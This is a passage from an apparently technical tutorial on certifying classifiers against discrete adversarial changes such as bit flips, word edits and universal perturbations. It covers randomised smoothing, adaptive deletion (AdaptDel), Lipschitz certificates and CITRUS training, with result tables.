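If the attacker flips k bits, only those k positions matter, because the noise affects all the others in the same way before and after the attack. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore sort the noisy copies into k + 1 groups by how many of the k bits differ from the original input. With a flip probability of 0.2, a copy that differs in j of them is 4^(k−2j) times as likely to come from the original input as from the altered one.

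For two flips, the groups have probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 before the attack and 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64 after it. The worst case again fills the groups in that order, so if A starts with 0.97, it has 0.64, 0.32 and 0.01 in them. These become 0.04, 0.32 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52, so we can certify two flips.

The table gives the share of votes that the winning label needs for each budget.

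| Budget k | Noise flips 20% of bits | Noise flips 40% of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 74.7% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 80.4% |

More noise lowers the thresholds, but it also destroys more of the input, so the base classifier is less likely to reach them.

With a larger alphabet, a noisy symbol can match the original input, the altered input or neither, and there are 2k + 1 groups if every symbol has the same noise rate. The number of groups still does not depend on input length or alphabet size. Lee and colleagues had sorted the copies by the changes in all n positions, which can give up to (n + 1)² groups. For photographs with 150,528 colour values, their calculation took about four days for each budget and noise rate, though the result could be reused for any image of that size. Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certified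 accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds.

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labelling the same way under every allowed change. On the ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 possible labels, it was 53.8% for one changed value, 33.8% for three and 17.6% for seven, though seven values are a tiny part of such an image.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the certificate misses. They used handwritten digits reduced to black and white pixels and tried every change of one or two pixels.

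| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy found by trying every change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

When two pixels could change, the certificate failed to cover about 15% of the images even though no attack on them existed. Knowing more about the classifier can reduce these failures. For decision trees that use each feature at most once, Lee and colleagues calculated the exact worst case. On a collection of molecules described by 1,024 bits, the exact result differed from the general bound by an average of 0.36 for one flipped bit and 0.40 for two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

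### The cost of sampling

So far we have assumed that we know the exact vote, but there are too many possible copies to check. In practice, we draw a random sample and use it to calculate a lower limit for the winning label's true share. The certificate then has a small probability of being wrong, which we choose.

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 copies get the label A. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is about 87%, just short of the 87.5% needed to certify one flip. With 9,000 out of 10,000, the lower limit is about 89%, which is enough.

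Sampling also limits the budget when the vote is unanimous. If all 1,000 copies agree, we can conclude only that the true share is above 99.31%. With 20% noise, this is just enough to certify four flips. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation but certifies only nine.

Lee and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per input, and Bojchevski and colleagues used a million for graphs. The graph calculations still took only about half a second per node, because each noisy copy of the graph provides a vote for every node in it.

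### Different noise for zeros and ones

As the earlier graph example showed, flipping even 1% of the possible edges can add so many false edges that they far outnumber the real ones. The same problem affects any string of bits with few 1s. One dataset used by Bojchevski and colleagues records which of 2,879 words appear in the abstract of each scientific paper. An average abstract contains about 51 of them. If the noise flips 10% of all bits, it adds about 283 words and removes about five, so most of the words in the resulting text are noise.

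They therefore chose separate rates for turning 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s. With rates of 1% and 60%, the noise adds about 28 words to an average abstract and removes 30. The table gives the average number of removed or added words they could certify for a graph neural network, which also uses the citations between papers.

| 0s the noise turns into 1s | 1s the noise turns into 0s | Certified removals | Certified additions |
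|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Removals are easier to certify because the noise already removes many words. When the noise adds words at a rate of 1% and removes them at a rate of 60%, the winning label needs 70% of the votes to withstand one removal and 82.5% to withstand one addition. It needs 82% to withstand two removals and 98.6% to withstand two additions.

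The last row uses noise that only removes words. Each added word then survives in 20% of the altered input's copies. This noise could never produce those copies from the original, so we know nothing about how the base classifier labels them. If the attacker adds three words, 51% of copies (0.8³) lose all of them. With four, only 41% do, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify four additions.

A certificate for removals can still protect against additions. Suppose an attacker has already added false edges to the graph we observe. Removing those edges would recover the clean graph, so if the certificate covers that many removals, the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean graph.

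The choice of noise rates for the words in abstracts changed accuracy on unaltered data by at most two percentage points, and some noise improved it. Accuracy was more sensitive to noise in the edges. Added edges were the hardest change to certify, since most papers have so few edges that a few false ones can outweigh them. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph models they tested is really robust.

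### Deleting words at random

Replacing symbols at random does not give a certificate for edit distance, because an inserted word moves every later word to a new position. Random deletion avoids this problem because two texts that differ by one edit often produce the same copy when each copy keeps only a few words.

Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability 0.9, and 80% of the copies get the label A. One edit can then have the following effects.

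- **Replacing a word.** The old word survives in 10% of the copies, and these may no longer occur after the attack. The other 90% are as likely as before. A's share can fall by at most 10 percentage points, to 70%.
- **Inserting a word.** The noise deletes the new word from 90% of the altered text's copies, which then look like copies of the original. A's share is at least 0.9 × 80% = 72%.
- **Removing a word.** The altered text's copies look like the 90% of original copies that had already lost the word. Even if all the votes against A were among those, they would make up only 20/90 = 22%, so A keeps at least 78%.

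For r edits of the same kind, 0.9 becomes 0.9^r. Replacement is still the worst case, so it limits the budget. Since 0.9⁶ is 53% and 0.9⁷ is 48%, the method can certify at most six edits at a deletion rate of 90%.

Masking words instead of deleting them gives a similar limit but covers only replacements. On spam emails, masking 90% of words certified an average of 5.09 replacements and deleting 90% certified an average of 5.03 edits of any kind, so covering insertions and deletions as well barely reduced the average number of certified changes.

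A fixed deletion rate of 90% leaves one word of a ten-word message but 100 words of a 1,000-word text, which is probably more than the classifier needs. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore raise the rate with the length of the text. For film reviews, they set it to 90% or 1 − 23/length, whichever is higher, so that a long review keeps about 23 words on average. For a 1,000-word review, the rate is 97.7%, which raises the limit on replaced words from six to 29.

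The proof is harder than for a fixed deletion rate because inserting or removing a word changes the text's length and therefore the rate. A given copy is then no longer equally likely to come from the original and the edited text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues sort the copies by how many words remain and again assume the least favourable votes. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep from texts in each group.

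The table gives the accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the average number of certified edits. Misclassified texts count as 0.

| Task | No smoothing | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
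| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Deleting words lowers accuracy more when the task requires more of the text. A few words are often enough to recognise spam, but not to tell a three-star review from a four-star one. When Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%, accuracy on spam fell only from 98.2% to 97.7%, while the average number of certified edits rose from 0.53 to 11.58. On business reviews, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 48.4%, and the average number of certified edits rose only from 0.16 to 1.41.

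The ball grows so quickly with the budget that these gains look enormous when we count texts. For the median spam email, the certified ball grew from at least about 10³⁹ texts with the fixed rate to 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. Despite its larger certificates, AdaptDel performed only about as well as the fixed rate against five existing attacks.

Each text required 5,000 noisy copies, and AdaptDel took two to four seconds per text on one high-end graphics processor. The copies are short, so they are quick to classify.

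### Certificates without sampling

If we know a network's parameters, we can also bound its output directly. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes, layer by layer. If the lower limit of the winning label's score is above the upper limit of every other label's score, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

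These intervals become too wide if the attacker can replace any character with any other, because each position could then hold anything and the intervals would cover every text of the same length. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues instead ran the first part of the network on every text with one typo, calculated the intervals from the results, and stretched them to cover several typos. This stretching is not valid for insertions and deletions, which change the length of the text.

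*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a news classifier gives "sport" a score of 3.1 and the runner-up, "business", 0.4. If each edit can reduce the difference between two scores by at most 1, "sport" still leads by at least 0.7 after two edits. One run of the classifier is enough to certify two edits.

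Abad Rocamora and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), proves that this product is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. The usual edit distance compares sequences of characters, but layers pass on sequences of vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use an extension of it. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length.

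An ordinary network's constant is usually too large for useful certificates. On single sentences from film reviews, one network had a bound of 129, so the winning score would have to lead by more than 129 to guarantee that a single edit could not change the prediction. The network labelled 87.2% of unaltered sentences correctly, but the researchers could verify none of those predictions. They then divided each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps the overall constant at or below 1. Accuracy fell to 66.6%, but they could now verify correct predictions for 7.2% of all sentences.

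They also tried adding a term to the training objective that penalizes a large constant. The network with the highest verified accuracy, 55.7%, had an accuracy of 56.2% and behaved almost like a constant classifier, which is robust but useless.

On AG-News, a collection of news texts with four topics, the best constrained network was 74.80% accurate without an attack. The table compares four ways of measuring its accuracy when an attacker can insert, delete or replace characters.

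| Method | One edit | Two edits | Time for one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 seconds |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | not possible | 32 seconds |
| Trying every edit | 62.07% | too slow | 29 seconds |
| Searching for an attack | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7 seconds |

The certificate is about 3,000 times as fast as trying every edit, but it misses more than a third of the texts that are robust to one edit. For two edits, we only know that the share of robust texts is between 13.93%, which the certificate proves, and 46.47%, the share for which the search found no edits that changed the prediction. The range was much narrower for a set of fake and genuine news articles, where one network's accuracy under two edits was between 75.33% and 79.33%, though that test used only 50 articles.

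The experiments used small networks with one convolutional layer, which reads a few neighbouring characters at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to certify this way. Their Lipschitz constant has no upper limit without changes to the design, and they usually read groups of characters, so one edit can change how the text is divided. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it treats the base classifier as a black box.

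### Certificates for universal perturbations

An input-specific certificate also covers universal perturbations and fixed-position attackers, because neither can succeed on more inputs than an input-specific attacker.

Such a certificate can be far too strict for a defender who faces only universal attackers. In the earlier example with a 3-bit address, an input-specific attacker can change every prediction, so we cannot certify any input. But flipping the same data bit in every input changes at most one prediction in eight, so a classifier that makes no mistakes without an attack is still correct at least seven times out of eight. With no certified inputs, the defender would wrongly conclude that this classifier is useless.

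*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) uses the shared perturbation to reduce this loss. Against a universal attacker, the learner should minimise the highest average loss that any single change can cause. This is harder than ordinary robust training, because we cannot find the worst change for each input separately.

Their solution is to ignore changes that fool too few inputs. Suppose the best universal perturbation fools κ inputs. For any k up to κ, we can limit the search on each input to changes that fool at least k inputs in total. The best universal perturbation is still among them, so the average of each input's worst loss is still an upper bound on the average loss it causes. Raising k can rule out more changes, which can tighten the bound but never loosen it.

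In the earlier example with four inputs, an input-specific attacker succeeded on three quarters of them by using one perturbation that fooled two inputs and another that fooled only one. If we keep only perturbations that fool at least two inputs, we exclude the second perturbation, and the bound falls to one half, which equals the universal attacker's success rate.

Xu and Singh's training method, CITRUS, uses k = 2 and approximates the set of remaining changes. For each image in a small batch, it finds a damaging change, then trains the network to withstand that change on all the other images. It doesn't train the network to withstand an image's own change on that image, because the change helps a universal attacker only if it also fools other images. To make the network easier to certify, CITRUS trains on interval bounds for a small region around each change.

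In tests on small photographs, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, CITRUS had up to 10.3% higher accuracy on unaltered images than earlier certified training methods. Its certified accuracy against universal perturbations was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for training on universal attacks without certified bounds.

The argument about shared changes holds for fixed bit flips or symbol shifts as well as for pixel changes. The training method would need something other than its small regions, because there are no values between two symbols.

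For small budgets on discrete data, we can certify against universal perturbations by testing all of them. For up to three flips of 100 bits, the sampling test described earlier needs about 524 million runs of the classifier, which take nine minutes at a million runs per second. Allowing up to five flips would increase the time to about three days. If the worst fixed change alters 12% of the predictions in the sample, we can be 95% confident, without assuming anything about the classifier, that no fixed change within the budget alters more than 17% of predictions overall.
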